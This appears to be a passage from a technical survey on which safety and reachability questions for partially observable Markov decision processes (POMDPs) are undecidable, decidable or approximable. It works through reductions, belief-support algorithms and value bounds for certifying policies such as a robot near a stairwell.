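### From a ratio of 1.25 to a gap

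If the word repeats the same block enough times, the automaton can distinguish a 1.25 ratio of double's wins to sum's wins from an even ratio with high probability. It keeps a running score of double's wins minus sum's wins, accepts once sum is 20 ahead, and rejects once double is 2,000 ahead. If n = m, the score is a fair random walk, and sum gets 20 ahead first with probability 2,000/2,020, about 0.99. If double wins five times for every four wins of sum, the probability that sum ever gets 20 ahead is only 0.8^20, about 0.01. The score takes about 2,000 values, so finite memory is enough.

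Condon and Lipton use a shortcut that increases the ratio itself. The automaton also tracks n − m modulo a fixed number, for which Rote uses 12. If the remainder is not 0, the counts differ. If it is 0, unequal counts differ by at least 12, and double is then at least 2^11 = 2,048 times as likely to win as sum.

A computation of k steps needs 2k such comparisons, one for each counter at each step. The automaton marks a copy of the computation "correct" if sum wins every comparison and "incorrect" if double wins every one. The comparisons use separate coins, so their probabilities multiply. If all the counters are right, the two marks are equally likely. A single wrong counter makes "incorrect" at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct", since no other comparison favours sum. At most four comparisons run at the same time, so the automaton needs only finite memory.

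The word then repeats the claimed computation many times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" mark and rejects at the tenth "incorrect" mark, or if the word ends before either occurs.

- If the machine halts, a word can repeat its true computation. Ten "incorrect" marks come first with probability 1/1,024, so the automaton accepts a long enough word with probability above 0.99.
- If the machine never halts, every copy contains an error, even if the copies differ from one another. The automaton then rejects every word with probability at least 0.99.

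Larger constants bring these probabilities as close to 1 as desired, but the words involved are enormous. Rote estimates that a halting computation of k steps needs about 5 · 4^(k²) copies, or about 8 × 10^60 for a ten-step computation.

### Which values an algorithm can approximate

In the POMDP built this way, the best probability of reaching the target is either above 0.99 or at most 0.01, and no algorithm can decide which. Fijalkow and colleagues state the result for values above 2/3 and below 1/3. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), which extends work first published in 1999, shows that no algorithm can guarantee an approximation error below 1/2. Always answering 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2. If an algorithm guaranteed an error of at most 0.49, its answer would be above 1/2 for values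 above 0.99 and at most 1/2 for values of at most 0.01, so it would solve the halting problem. Moving the two bounds closer to 1 and 0 extends the argument to every guaranteed error below 1/2.

The paper by Madani and colleagues covers planning problems where the horizon is infinite or has no fixed limit and the agent has only probabilistic information about the state. The undecidable problems include threshold problems for total reward, average reward and avoiding bad states. Their approximation result applies only to undiscounted objectives.

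If some policy in a single-observation POMDP reaches the stairwell with probability above 0.01, a program that tries all action sequences in order of length will eventually find one that does. If no policy does, the program runs forever. A safety certifier needs to prove this second case, but no proof method can cover every such POMDP. If each one had a checkable certificate, a program could search for an unsafe sequence and a certificate at the same time, and one search would always succeed, which would make the problem decidable.

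A guarantee that every policy reaches a target with at least some probability is easier to establish. Condon and Lipton prove that if every policy eventually reaches the target with probability at least p, then every policy comes within any chosen error of p in a number of steps that is doubly exponential in the number of states. Suppose the agent observes nothing and some sequence of actions avoids the target with certainty for 2^n steps, where n is the number of states. Two of the belief supports must be the same, so the agent can avoid the target forever by repeating the actions between them. If the agent cannot avoid the target forever, every 2^n steps therefore add some minimum probability of reaching it. The result also holds for agents that react to observations.

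As a result, an algorithm can approximate the minimum probability of falling down the stairs, which the most careful policy achieves, but not the maximum, which the worst policy achieves. Fijalkow and colleagues likewise report that safety values can be approximated in all POMDPs.

### Limit-sure reachability

The two-counter reduction does not show that checking whether the value is exactly 1 is undecidable, because its automaton rejects even a true computation with probability about 1/1,024. Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj proved in 2010 that this problem, limit-sure reachability, is also undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) gives a slightly generalised version of their construction.

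The reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether a probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) A accepts any word with probability above 1/2. A second automaton B reads its input in rounds, each containing many words for A. At the start of a round, B tosses a hidden coin. On heads, B accepts permanently if A accepts every word in the round. On tails, B rejects permanently if A rejects every word in the round. Otherwise, B goes on to the next round.

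Suppose A accepts some word with probability 0.6, and each round repeats that word 20 times. B then accepts in a round with probability 0.5 · 0.6^20 and rejects with probability 0.5 · 0.4^20, so acceptance is about 3,300 times as likely. Both probabilities are tiny, but a few hundred thousand rounds make a decision almost certain. More repetitions per round, and more rounds, bring the probability of acceptance as close to 1 as desired. If A accepts no word with probability above 1/2, B is never more likely to accept than to reject in any round, so its overall acceptance probability is at most 1/2. Deciding whether the value of B is 1 would therefore solve the emptiness problem for A.

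In a fully observed MDP, some policy always attains the maximum reachability probability, so limit-sure and almost-sure reachability coincide. In POMDPs, almost-sure reachability is decidable but limit-sure reachability is not.

### Automata with seven states

The two-counter reduction produces automata that grow with the machine, but a reduction from Post's correspondence problem shows that the threshold problem is undecidable even for small POMDPs. The input to Post's problem is a list of word pairs, and the question is whether some sequence of pairs, possibly with repeats, spells the same text when the first words are joined as when the second words are joined. For the pairs (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11), the sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 gives 101110011 both ways. Post's problem is undecidable even with only five pairs.

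Rote turns each pair into a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to joining words. The upper and lower texts v and w become decimal fractions 0.v and 0.w, and the matrix product computes −(0.v − 0.w)² + 10^(−2|v|)/99, where |v| is the length of v. With a suitable choice of digits, this number is positive exactly when v = w, so the squared difference detects equality, as in the coin test. Further steps turn the matrix entries into probabilities. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) also starts from Post's problem and proves three questions undecidable: whether a PFA accepts some word with probability exactly 1/2, at least 1/4, or more than 1/8.

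The emptiness problem remains undecidable for the following sizes.

| What varies from instance to instance | States | Letters | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting distribution | 7 | 6 | 1/7 |
| Starting distribution and transition probabilities | 7 | 4 | 1/7 |
| Only the starting distribution | 28 | 2 | 1/28 |
| Starting distribution and transition probabilities | 18 | 2 | 1/18 |
| Only a reward between 0 and 1 for ending in each state | 6 | 5 | Any between 0 and 1 |

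Adding the "stop" action turns the automaton in the first row into a fixed POMDP with nine states and seven actions. No algorithm can take an initial belief for this POMDP and decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability above 1/7. Volker Claus showed in 1981 that the emptiness problem is decidable for two-state automata. Rote expects that an undecidability proof for three to five states would need a completely different approach.

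The margins in these small automata are tiny. If a solution uses ten word pairs and spells 40 digits, the automaton accepts it with probability only about 7 × 10^(−104) above 1/7. The construction of Gimbert and Oualhadj uses a few more states to avoid this weakness. It yields PFAs with 15 states and six letters whose value is either 1 or at most 0.01, and no algorithm can decide which.

### What a certifier can drop

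A certifier may avoid these undecidability results by asking a narrower question, because the proofs above depend on an unbounded horizon, a search over all policies, exactly known probabilities and models constructed for the proofs.

If the requirement has a time limit, such as no fall during the 10,000 steps that a battery lasts, a certifier has only finitely many deterministic policies to compare. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) lists this case as decidable but PSPACE-hard. However, a long time limit cannot replace an infinite horizon. No algorithm can compute from the model a horizon after which the best probability is within 0.01 of its limit, because trying all words up to that length would then decide whether the machine halts. Discounting reduces the weight of the distant future and makes values approximable, but Latha and colleagues show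 that the strict threshold problem is still undecidable for expected discounted reward and for CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes.

The easiest way to make verification decidable is often to check one trained policy instead of searching over all policies. If the policy has finite memory, this takes polynomial time in the size of its induced Markov chain. The result applies only to that policy, so the certifier has to repeat the check after every update. The memory must be finite because a policy with unlimited memory could simulate a two-counter machine and take a particular action, such as walking down the stairs, when the machine halts. Checking whether the policy ever takes that action would then be undecidable, even in a deterministic environment.

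A certifier who needs a bound for all policies can still compute one, but it may be loose. An agent that sees the state can always ignore it, so the value of the fully observed MDP is an upper bound on the POMDP's value. If an agent must choose between two doors without listening, this bound is 1, while the true value is 1/2. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the model checkers PRISM and Storm compute sound lower and upper bounds for POMDPs, but that these bounds are not guaranteed in general to converge to the value.

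Dropping exact knowledge of the probabilities does not make the general problem decidable. An ordinary POMDP is an uncertain model whose set of possible probability values has just one element, so any algorithm for uncertain models would also have to solve ordinary POMDPs. However, the two-counter proof depends on exactly matched coins. If double's coins came up heads with probability 0.501 and sum's with probability 0.5, then for n = m = 1,000 double would win about 54 times as often as sum, and the automaton would treat a correct counter as wrong. The proof therefore does not directly apply if every probability in the model is uncertain by some minimum amount, though this does not supply an algorithm for such models. Tolerating an error in the answer does not make the problem decidable either, because of the gap.

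The hardest part to drop is the possibility of a specially constructed model, such as a robot whose sensors never report anything and whose motors check the arithmetic of a counter machine. No engineer would design one, but a certifier cannot exclude such models by limiting their size, since 15 states suffice for the gap. Allowing only simple probabilities does not exclude them either, because Rote shows that PFA emptiness remains undecidable with two letters when every transition probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. A certifier can instead prove that the model belongs to a class with a known algorithm. For example, Fijalkow and colleagues can approximate the reachability value whenever the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. The version of the Tiger problem in which opening a door ends the run meets this condition, because the tiger stays where it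 is while the agent listens. The noisy corridor meets it too, because a move that does not reach the goal always leaves the agent in the cell it was in. A longer corridor with two look-alike cells on each side of the goal would not, because a noisy move from an outer cell could end in either of the two.

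## Decision procedures for probability-one questions and restricted POMDPs

The undecidability proofs for POMDPs depend on comparing tiny probabilities. When a requirement must hold with probability 1, it matters only whether a probability is zero. An algorithm can then decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1. For POMDPs in which the agent regularly learns the true state, or never loses information about it, algorithms can also approximate probabilities.

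### The belief-support graph

The probability that a policy reaches the target from a given belief is the belief-weighted average of its probabilities of reaching the target from each hidden state. This average is 1 only if the probability is 1 from every state with positive weight. A policy that succeeds almost surely from a belief of 0.5 left and 0.5 right therefore also succeeds almost surely from 0.999 left and 0.001 right. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use this fact to replace each belief with its support, the set of states that have positive probability.

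*Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík et al., 2014) gives the update rule for belief supports. After an action and an observation, the new support contains every state that fits the observation and that the action can lead to from some state in the old support. The rule uses no probabilities, and it produces a graph with at most 2ⁿ − 1 nodes for n states.

Suppose a move in the three-cell corridor now fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the agent where it is. The three states have seven non-empty subsets, but only four can occur as belief supports because the agent can tell the goal from the end cells.

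| Support | East leads to | West leads to |
|---|---|---|
| {left, right} | {goal} or {left, right} | {goal} or {left, right} |
| {left} | {goal} or {left} | {left} |
| {right} | {right} | {goal} or {right} |
| {goal} | (the run ends) | (the run ends) |

If this graph is treated as an ordinary MDP, with some positive probability on each arrow, a policy that reaches {goal} almost surely in it may fail to do so in the POMDP. In the MDP, always moving east from {left, right} works, because every move has another chance of reaching {goal}. In the corridor, an agent that started in the right cell would push against the wall for ever. Junges, Jansen and Seshia present almost-sure reachability in the two models as equivalent, but *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives a POMDP with a single action for which the MDP of supports reaches its target almost surely and the POMDP does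 not.

A correct procedure also keeps track of the hidden state:

1. List all supports that contain no bad state.
2. In each listed support, keep only the actions that cannot lead to a support outside the list.
3. Remove a support if, for at least one of its states, no run that uses only kept actions leads from that state to the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In the corridor, step 3 removes nothing, since the left cell has a path to the goal by moving east and the right cell by moving west, so the answer for {left, right} is yes. One winning policy picks uniformly at random among the kept actions. From every hidden state, this policy reaches the target within some fixed number of steps with probability at least some fixed p > 0. The probability of missing it in k successive blocks of that length is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which goes to 0. Conversely, the procedure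 never removes a support that a winning policy visits, because the policy's own actions provide the paths.

Suppose a stairwell replaces the western wall. Moving west from {left} or {left, right} may end on the stairs, so step 2 drops that action. Only east remains in {left, right}, and moving east never gets an agent out of the right cell, so step 3 removes that support. The supports {left} and {right} stay on the list. An agent can therefore reach the goal almost surely without falling if and only if it knows its cell.

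That second answer is correct but easy to misread. An agent that moves east 20 times and then west until the run ends falls with probability 0.5 · 10^(−20). More eastward moves reduce this further, so success is limit-sure and the value is 1. The graph does not record how unlikely the left cell has become.

### Exponential time, and some cheaper questions

The procedure takes time polynomial in the number of supports, which is exponential in the number of states. A model with 40 states can have about a trillion supports. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger proved in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) that almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-hard, so it is EXPTIME-complete and no polynomial-time algorithm exists. They also showed that winning policies may need exponential memory.

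Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) report in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* that the problem is NP-complete if a policy may use only the current observation. Junges, Jansen and Seshia also avoid building the whole graph of belief supports. They use a SAT solver to find simple policies that reach supports already known to be winning, then add these policies to the model as shortcuts and search again. This method handled POMDPs with billions of supports, whereas their version that builds the full graph with decision diagrams scaled poorly. The SAT-based method may miss some winning supports, but it never wrongly labels a support as winning.

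The set of winning supports can shield a learning agent by blocking any action that might lead out of the set. The certifier needs to know only which transitions are possible to build this shield. The shield prevents falls but doesn't by itself ensure that the agent arrives. In the corridor without stairs, a trained policy that always moves east stays within the winning supports forever but never arrives. Junges and colleagues guarantee arrival only under additional assumptions, which they call mild.

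It is much easier to decide whether any policy can reach a bad state with positive probability. A policy that picks all actions at random follows every possible path with positive probability, so we only need to search the graph of states for a path to the bad state. If no path exists, no policy can reach that state, however it was trained and whatever it observes.

Staying safe for ever with positive probability is harder. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms that look alike, one safe for ever and the other with a chance of a fall at every step. The support stays {room 1, room 2} until the fall, so in the MDP of supports the agent falls with probability 1, although it may be in the safe room. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) solve this by finding the states from which an agent that knows its state can stay safe almost surely, then searching for a safe path to one of them. They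 prove that if no such path exists, every policy eventually fails.

Knowing that a policy can reach the target almost surely also doesn't establish how long it will take. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014) minimise the expected total cost among policies that reach the target almost surely. If each step costs 1, this total is the expected time to reach the target. An algorithm can approximate the minimum if all costs are positive integers, but the minimum can be doubly exponential in the size of the POMDP. If costs may also be negative, no algorithm can approximate it.

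### Visiting a place for ever

A Büchi objective requires the agent to visit a set of states, such as those at a charger, infinitely often. A co-Büchi objective requires it to visit certain bad states only finitely often, so it may make mistakes at first but must eventually stop. A parity objective combines these by assigning each state a number, its priority, and requiring the highest priority that a run visits infinitely often to be even. Every LTL formula translates into a parity objective.

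*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) summarises which of these problems an algorithm can decide. The ω-regular objectives are the requirements that parity objectives can express. The table adds reachability and safety.

| Objective | Probability 1, any policy | Positive probability, any policy | Either, finite memory only |
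|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | EXPTIME-complete | Graph search | Same as for any policy |
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Same as for any policy |
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Co-Büchi | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity | Undecidable | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

Almost-sure Büchi objectives are decidable because they amount to repeated almost-sure reachability. Each return to the target set has probability 1, so returning infinitely often does too. The support procedure for almost-sure reachability therefore needs little change.

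When a requirement permits finitely many mistakes, the agent can take risks that shrink over time. Suppose the robot in the corridor with the stairwell restarts in a random end cell after every arrival and every fall, and has to arrive infinitely often but fall only finitely often. In round n it can move east n times and then west until the round ends. It falls in that round with probability 0.5 · 10^(−n), so the expected number of falls over its unlimited life is 0.5 · (0.1 + 0.01 + …), about 0.056, and the number of falls is finite with probability 1. But the robot has to count without limit, because with finite memory its chance of falling in a round cannot shrink towards 0 and it keeps falling forever.

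Whether an agent can take ever-smaller risks depends on the probabilities, and this makes the co-Büchi problem undecidable. Consider a robot that must be off course only finitely often but cannot tell whether it is on course. It feeds words to a probabilistic automaton. After each word, an off-course robot gets back on course with probability 1/2, while an on-course robot goes off course if the automaton rejects the word.

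The robot can never be sure that it is on course, so it has to complete infinitely many words, each of which may take it off course. It succeeds almost surely exactly when it can find words whose rejection probabilities shrink fast enough, such as 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Such words exist exactly when the automaton's value is 1, and Gimbert and Oualhadj proved that no algorithm can decide whether it is.

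A variant covers the question of whether a Büchi objective can be met with positive probability. Each accepted word now counts as a visit to the charger, and a rejected word sends the robot to a dead end. With the same rejection probabilities, the probability that the robot is never rejected is at least 1 − (1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1/2. If the automaton's value is below 1, the probability of infinitely many acceptances in a row is 0.

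Restricting policies to finite memory removes this difficulty. A finite-state controller induces a finite Markov chain, and in a finite chain the graph alone determines which states recur forever. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol proved that if any finite-state controller satisfies a parity objective almost surely, then one with at most 2^(3dn) memory nodes does, where d is the number of priorities and n the number of states. For ten states and three priorities, the bound is 2^90, about 10^27.

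Remembering only the support is not enough here, so the proof starts from an arbitrary winning controller and merges its memory nodes. A merged node picks at random among all the actions its original nodes used. The difficult step is showing that these additional actions don't destroy the sets of states in which the original controller settled. The paper argues that finite memory is the case that matters in practice, since a real controller has to be finite. A negative answer rules out finite controllers of every size, including any neural network that runs on a real computer. The procedure applies only to probability 1 and to positive probability, and thresholds such as 0.99 remain undecidable even for finite-memory policies.

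### POMDPs that reveal the state

Support-based methods fail for co-Büchi objectives because the agent's uncertainty about the state can last forever. Belly and colleagues study two conditions that prevent this. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent knows the exact state infinitely often with probability 1. It is strongly revealing if every transition has a positive probability of producing a signal that identifies the new state.

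One version of the Tiger problem is strongly revealing. Listening gives the correct hint with probability 0.8, the wrong hint with probability 0.15, and an infallible signal with probability 0.05. The agent can listen until it receives an infallible signal, which happens within 100 attempts with probability above 0.99, and then open the safe door. Success is therefore almost-sure, whereas it is only limit-sure in the standard problem.

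For strongly revealing POMDPs, deciding whether some policy satisfies a parity objective almost surely is EXPTIME-complete. The algorithm gives each belief support the highest priority among its states and solves the resulting MDP of supports. This works because the agent keeps learning its exact state, so every state in a recurring support also recurs. Conversely, for any finite run that leaves the agent uncertain of its state, there is a positive probability that the same transitions occur with the state revealed at every step. A winning policy must also succeed after those revelations, so taking ever smaller risks does not help.

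In weakly revealing POMDPs, the problem is EXPTIME-complete for priorities 0, 1 and 2, which cover both Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, but undecidable for priorities 1, 2 and 3. The robot must reach the goal infinitely often and fall only finitely often, which takes priorities 1, 2 and 3, with 2 for the goal, 3 for the stairs and 1 elsewhere. An agent that learns the state at the start of every round can still build up ever more confidence within a round.

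These results also help with POMDPs that never reveal their state. A verifier can add a small probability of revealing the state to every transition and solve the new model. Any policy for the original model can also be used in the new one by ignoring the added signals, so if no policy succeeds almost surely in the new model, none does in the original. If some policy does succeed in the new model, the question remains open for the original. Belly and colleagues suggest first solving the fully observed MDP, which takes polynomial time and may already give a negative answer.

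*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under strong revelation, an algorithm can also approximate the value of any parity objective in exponential time, an optimal policy always exists, and limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide. The proof reduces the parity objective to reaching a state that the agent knows exactly and from which it can win almost surely. An optimal policy for this can choose at random among actions that don't lower the value. With high probability, it settles the outcome within a bounded number of steps, so a finite-horizon computation is accurate enough to approximate the value.

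*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) extends this to average reward, which no algorithm can approximate for POMDPs in general. The paper first shows that if an agent stays within one end component of the MDP of supports, its best average reward does not depend on its initial belief. The agent can wait until its state is revealed and then move to whichever state it wants, and the steps this takes do not affect the long-run average. The original problem then reduces to a reachability problem in which the agent, whenever it learns its state, may commit to the best end component there. Committing takes it to a target with probability equal to that component's average reward, which lies between 0 and 1 because all rewards do.

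The problem is EXPTIME-complete, and remains EXPTIME-hard even for a fixed error just below 1/2. The hardness proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether some policy in a POMDP stays safe almost surely. The reduction adds revelations and random restarts to the POMDP and gives a reward of 1 in safe states. If a safe policy exists, the value is 1. Otherwise the restarts give every policy infinitely many chances to fail, and the value is 0.

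### POMDPs that never lose information

The other class, which Fijalkow and colleagues call posterior-deterministic, consists of the POMDPs in which the current state, the action and the next observation determine the next state. Each state in a support then has at most one successor for a given action and observation, so supports never grow, and an agent that knows the state at one point knows it from then on. The version of the Tiger problem that ends when a door opens is posterior-deterministic but not revealing, whereas a robot that becomes unsure of its position after every move and occasionally observes it exactly is revealing but not posterior-deterministic. Posterior-deterministic POMDPs also include models in which the agent sees everything except which of several fixed environments it is in, provided that it has a prior over them.

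Their algorithm for the reachability value builds a tree of possible beliefs, takes the probability of reaching the target within the tree as a lower bound, and adds the weight of all unresolved branches to get an upper bound. In general, this gap need not close, so the algorithm adds three operations:

- In the Tiger problem, the agent can listen for ever without changing the support {tiger left, tiger right}. The hints have different probabilities in the two states, so continued listening identifies the state with any desired confidence. The algorithm splits the belief into the two known states and averages their values, which gives ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1.
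- If the hints were equally likely in both states, listening would teach the agent nothing, and it could reach only finitely many beliefs. The algorithm then considers only the ways of leaving, and opening either door gives a value of 1/2.
- In the corridor, each eastward move without sight of the goal makes the left cell less likely, so the chance of resolving the run on the next move tends to 0. Once the left cell's probability is small enough, the algorithm cuts it from the belief and adds it to the error. The remaining support, {right}, is easy to solve.

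Deciding this way whether the value is at least v + ε or below v takes at most triply exponential time, 2^(2^(2^p(n))) for some polynomial p. This is the worst case, and the algorithm can stop as soon as its upper and lower bounds on the value are close enough. The upper bound is the useful one for a certifier because, when the target is the bad event, it limits the probability of that event under every policy.

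### Using these results in certification

| Class of models | Cost of checking membership | What an algorithm can then do |
|---|---|---|
| All POMDPs | None | Decide almost-sure reachability, safety and Büchi objectives |
| Weakly revealing | EXPTIME-complete | Decide almost-sure parity with priorities 0, 1 and 2 |
| Strongly revealing | One pass over the transitions | Decide almost-sure parity, approximate parity and average-reward values |
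| Posterior-deterministic | One pass over the transitions | Approximate reachability values |

It is easy to check whether a written model belongs to either of the last two classes, but harder to check that the model is accurate, because both conditions require certain probabilities to be exactly zero. A signal that identifies a state must never occur in any other state. If the infallible signal in the Tiger problem were wrong once in a billion times, the model would no longer be strongly revealing. If the tiger could change rooms unheard equally rarely, the model would not be posterior-deterministic. Testing can't establish that a probability is zero, since even after a million readings without an error, an error rate of about three in a million is still consistent with the data at 95 per cent confidence.

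Some sensors fit the revealing condition by design. In the application that Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie describe, each sensor reports either the exact value or nothing. If the sensors' values together determine the state, and there is some chance that all of them report at once, the agent sometimes knows the state for certain. A camera that occasionally mistakes one object for another doesn't have this property.

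Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol argue that probability-one analysis is robust to errors in the transition probabilities. This holds when an error changes one positive probability into another, so the result for the corridor is the same whether moves fail with probability 0.1 or 0.4. Robustness fails when a probability assumed to be zero is actually positive. If a failed eastward move could drop the robot down the stairs with probability 10^(−9), the answer for an agent that knows it is in the left cell would change from yes to no.

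Probability-one requirements are also a poor fit for systems that sometimes fail whatever the policy does. If the hardware breaks with probability 10^(−6) at every step, a failure eventually occurs with probability 1 under every policy, and about 63 per cent of runs contain one within a million steps. Every policy therefore violates a requirement that no failure ever occurs, so the requirement cannot distinguish the best policy from the worst.

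A certifier can instead leave such failures out of the model, prove that the policy reaches its target almost surely without them, and account for them separately. The probability that a failure occurs before arrival is at most the failure rate times the expected number of steps. In the corridor without stairs, an agent that moves east or west at random arrives after about 2.2 steps on average, so hardware failures add a risk of at most 2.2 · 10^(−6). The certifier has to compute the expected time, because a policy that arrives almost surely may take so long that a failure is nearly certain to come first. For a given finite-state controller, it can do this by solving linear equations for the induced Markov chain.

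## Error bounds for discounted and finite-horizon POMDPs

The algorithms for revealing and posterior-deterministic POMDPs work only on restricted classes of models. A verifier can instead restrict the objective, so that events far in the future count for little or nothing. With discounted rewards, an algorithm can approximate the value of every POMDP to any precision. The computation can be enormous, and a small discounted cost doesn't always mean a small probability of an accident.

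### Cutting off the sum after N steps

Let R be the largest absolute reward in the model. An algorithm that ignores everything after step N misses at most

γ^N · R + γ^(N+1) · R + γ^(N+2) · R + … = γ^N · R / (1 − γ)

in any run. Since this holds for every run, it also holds for the expected reward of every policy and for the value. Latha and colleagues use this bound to prove that the discounted value of a POMDP is computable to any precision.

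With rewards up to 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and an allowed error of 0.01, the condition is 20 · 0.95^N ≤ 0.01, which gives N = 149. Each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 45 more steps. The discount factor matters much more, since the same error needs 11,508 steps at 0.999 and about 18 million at 0.999999.

In an MDP, a 149-step horizon requires 149 rounds of value iteration. In a POMDP, the best action can depend on everything the agent has done and observed. With two actions and two observations, each history has four possible one-step continuations, so there are 4^149 histories of length 149, or about 5 × 10^89. A computer that processed 10^18 of them per second would need about 10^64 years.

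### Polynomial memory, exponential time

An algorithm can search this tree with very little memory. For each history it keeps a list of weights α(s), the probability of seeing the history's observations and ending in state s, given the history's actions. This is the belief before the division that makes the numbers add up to 1. The best expected reward from there on is

V(α) = max over a of [ Σ_s α(s) · R(s, a) + Σ_o V(α_a,o) ],

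where α_a,o is the list of weights after action a and observation o, and V is 0 once the horizon is over. If the algorithm follows one branch at a time, it only has to store the weights along that branch. For a model with three states and a horizon of 149, that is about 450 numbers.

The threshold problem for a POMDP whose horizon is at most its number of states is therefore in PSPACE. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that it is PSPACE-complete. According to Latha and colleagues, the problem is PSPACE-hard even when the question is only whether some policy is certain to incur no cost.

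The hardness comes from logical formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "for some x, for every y, for some z, (x or y) and (not y or z)". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. In the corresponding POMDP, chance picks one of the two bracketed clauses and hides the choice from the agent. The agent then sets x, a fair coin sets y and the agent sees the result, and the agent sets z. The hidden state records the clause, the next variable and whether the clause is already true. The agent receives a penalty of 1 at the end if the clause is false. Since the agent doesn't know which clause was picked, it can be certain of avoiding the penalty only by making both clauses true however the coin lands, which is possible exactly when the formula is true. A formula with m clauses and n variables needs roughly 2mn states and n steps.

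Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, point out that the PSPACE result assumes a horizon written in unary, so a horizon of 149 takes 149 symbols to write. They know of no result for a horizon written in binary. That case is at least as hard as computing an optimal policy for an MDP with a binary horizon, which is EXPTIME-complete.

### Bounds from both sides

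Practical solvers avoid listing histories by working with beliefs. A plan consists of an action now and a further plan for each observation. Its expected reward from belief b is Σ_s b(s) · α(s), where α(s) here is the plan's expected reward from state s. The value is the maximum of these linear functions of the belief over all plans, so it is convex. The number of plans grows quickly, though. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and about 2.1 billion for five. Solvers can discard plans that are never the best, but exponentially many may remain.

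In a version of the Tiger problem, the discount factor is 0.95, opening the safe door earns a reward of 1, and hints are right with probability 0.85. From a belief of 1/2, opening a door at once earns 0.5 in expectation, and listening once and then following the hint earns 0.95 · 0.85 = 0.8075. Since a policy achieves 0.8075, it is a lower bound on the optimal value.

Point-based value iteration, which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun published in 2003, keeps only the best plan for each belief in a finite sample. It produces lower bounds on the optimal value, and Fijalkow and colleagues note that its error bound depends on how densely the sample covers the beliefs. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and every reachable belief is within distance δ of a sampled one, measured as the sum of absolute differences. Using a neighbour's plan then loses at most δ/(1 − γ) per round, and the discounted losses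 add up to at most δ/(1 − γ)². At a discount factor of 0.95, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with this bound requires δ to be at most 0.000025. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound guarantees.

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), introduced by Smith and Simmons in 2004, also keeps an upper bound. Convexity helps here, because the value at a belief between two others is at most the weighted average of their upper bounds. In the Tiger example, HSVI could start with an upper bound of 1 everywhere. Suppose it listens once, arrives at a belief of 0.85 and updates both bounds there before returning to 1/2:

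- At 0.85, opening a door earns 0.85. Listening again leads to a belief of 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 1/2 otherwise, which earns at least 0.95 · (0.745 · 0.97 + 0.255 · 0.8075) ≈ 0.882 and at most 0.95.
- At 1/2, listening therefore earns at least 0.95 · 0.882 ≈ 0.838 and at most 0.95 · 0.95 ≈ 0.903.

The gap has shrunk from 0.19 to 0.06. The true value is about 0.847, which the agent earns by listening until it has heard two more hints for one side than for the other.

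HSVI ends a search at depth t once the gap at the current belief is below ε/γ^t, because discounting multiplies that gap by γ^t when it is backed up to the initial belief. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is never more than 1/(1 − γ), so for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95 every search ends after at most 149 steps, the same number as in the truncation bound.

The model checkers PRISM and Storm also handle probabilities without discounting. They build a finite MDP of beliefs in one of two ways:

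- Discretisation replaces a belief by a lottery over nearby beliefs on a fixed grid, with the original belief as the average. On the grid 0, 1/2 and 1, the belief 0.85 becomes 1 with probability 0.7 and 1/2 with probability 0.3. This amounts to giving the agent free information, so it can only raise the best achievable probability and yields an upper bound.
- A cut-off stops the exploration at some belief and inserts a number there. For an upper bound this can be the value that the agent would have if it saw the state, and for a lower bound the probability that some fixed policy achieves.

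Without discounting, these bounds stay sound but may never meet. Suppose the hints in the Tiger problem are useless, so that the value is 1/2. An upper bound of 1 at belief 1/2 then never improves, because listening leads back to the same belief with the same bound. With a discount factor of 0.95, each update would multiply the bound by 0.95, so it would reach 1/2 after 14 updates.

A grid that contains the belief 1/2 solves this small model, but the two-counter POMDPs rule out any method that makes the bounds meet in every POMDP. Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee's Goal-HSVI converges without discounting, but it computes the expected cost of reaching a target when every step has a positive cost, not the probability of reaching it.

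### Why an exact threshold stays undecidable

An algorithm that can approximate a value to any precision may still be unable to compare it with a threshold. For example, let x be 2^(−k) if a given program halts after k steps, and 0 if it never halts. Running the program for n steps gives x to within 2^(−n), but deciding whether x > 0 means solving the halting problem.

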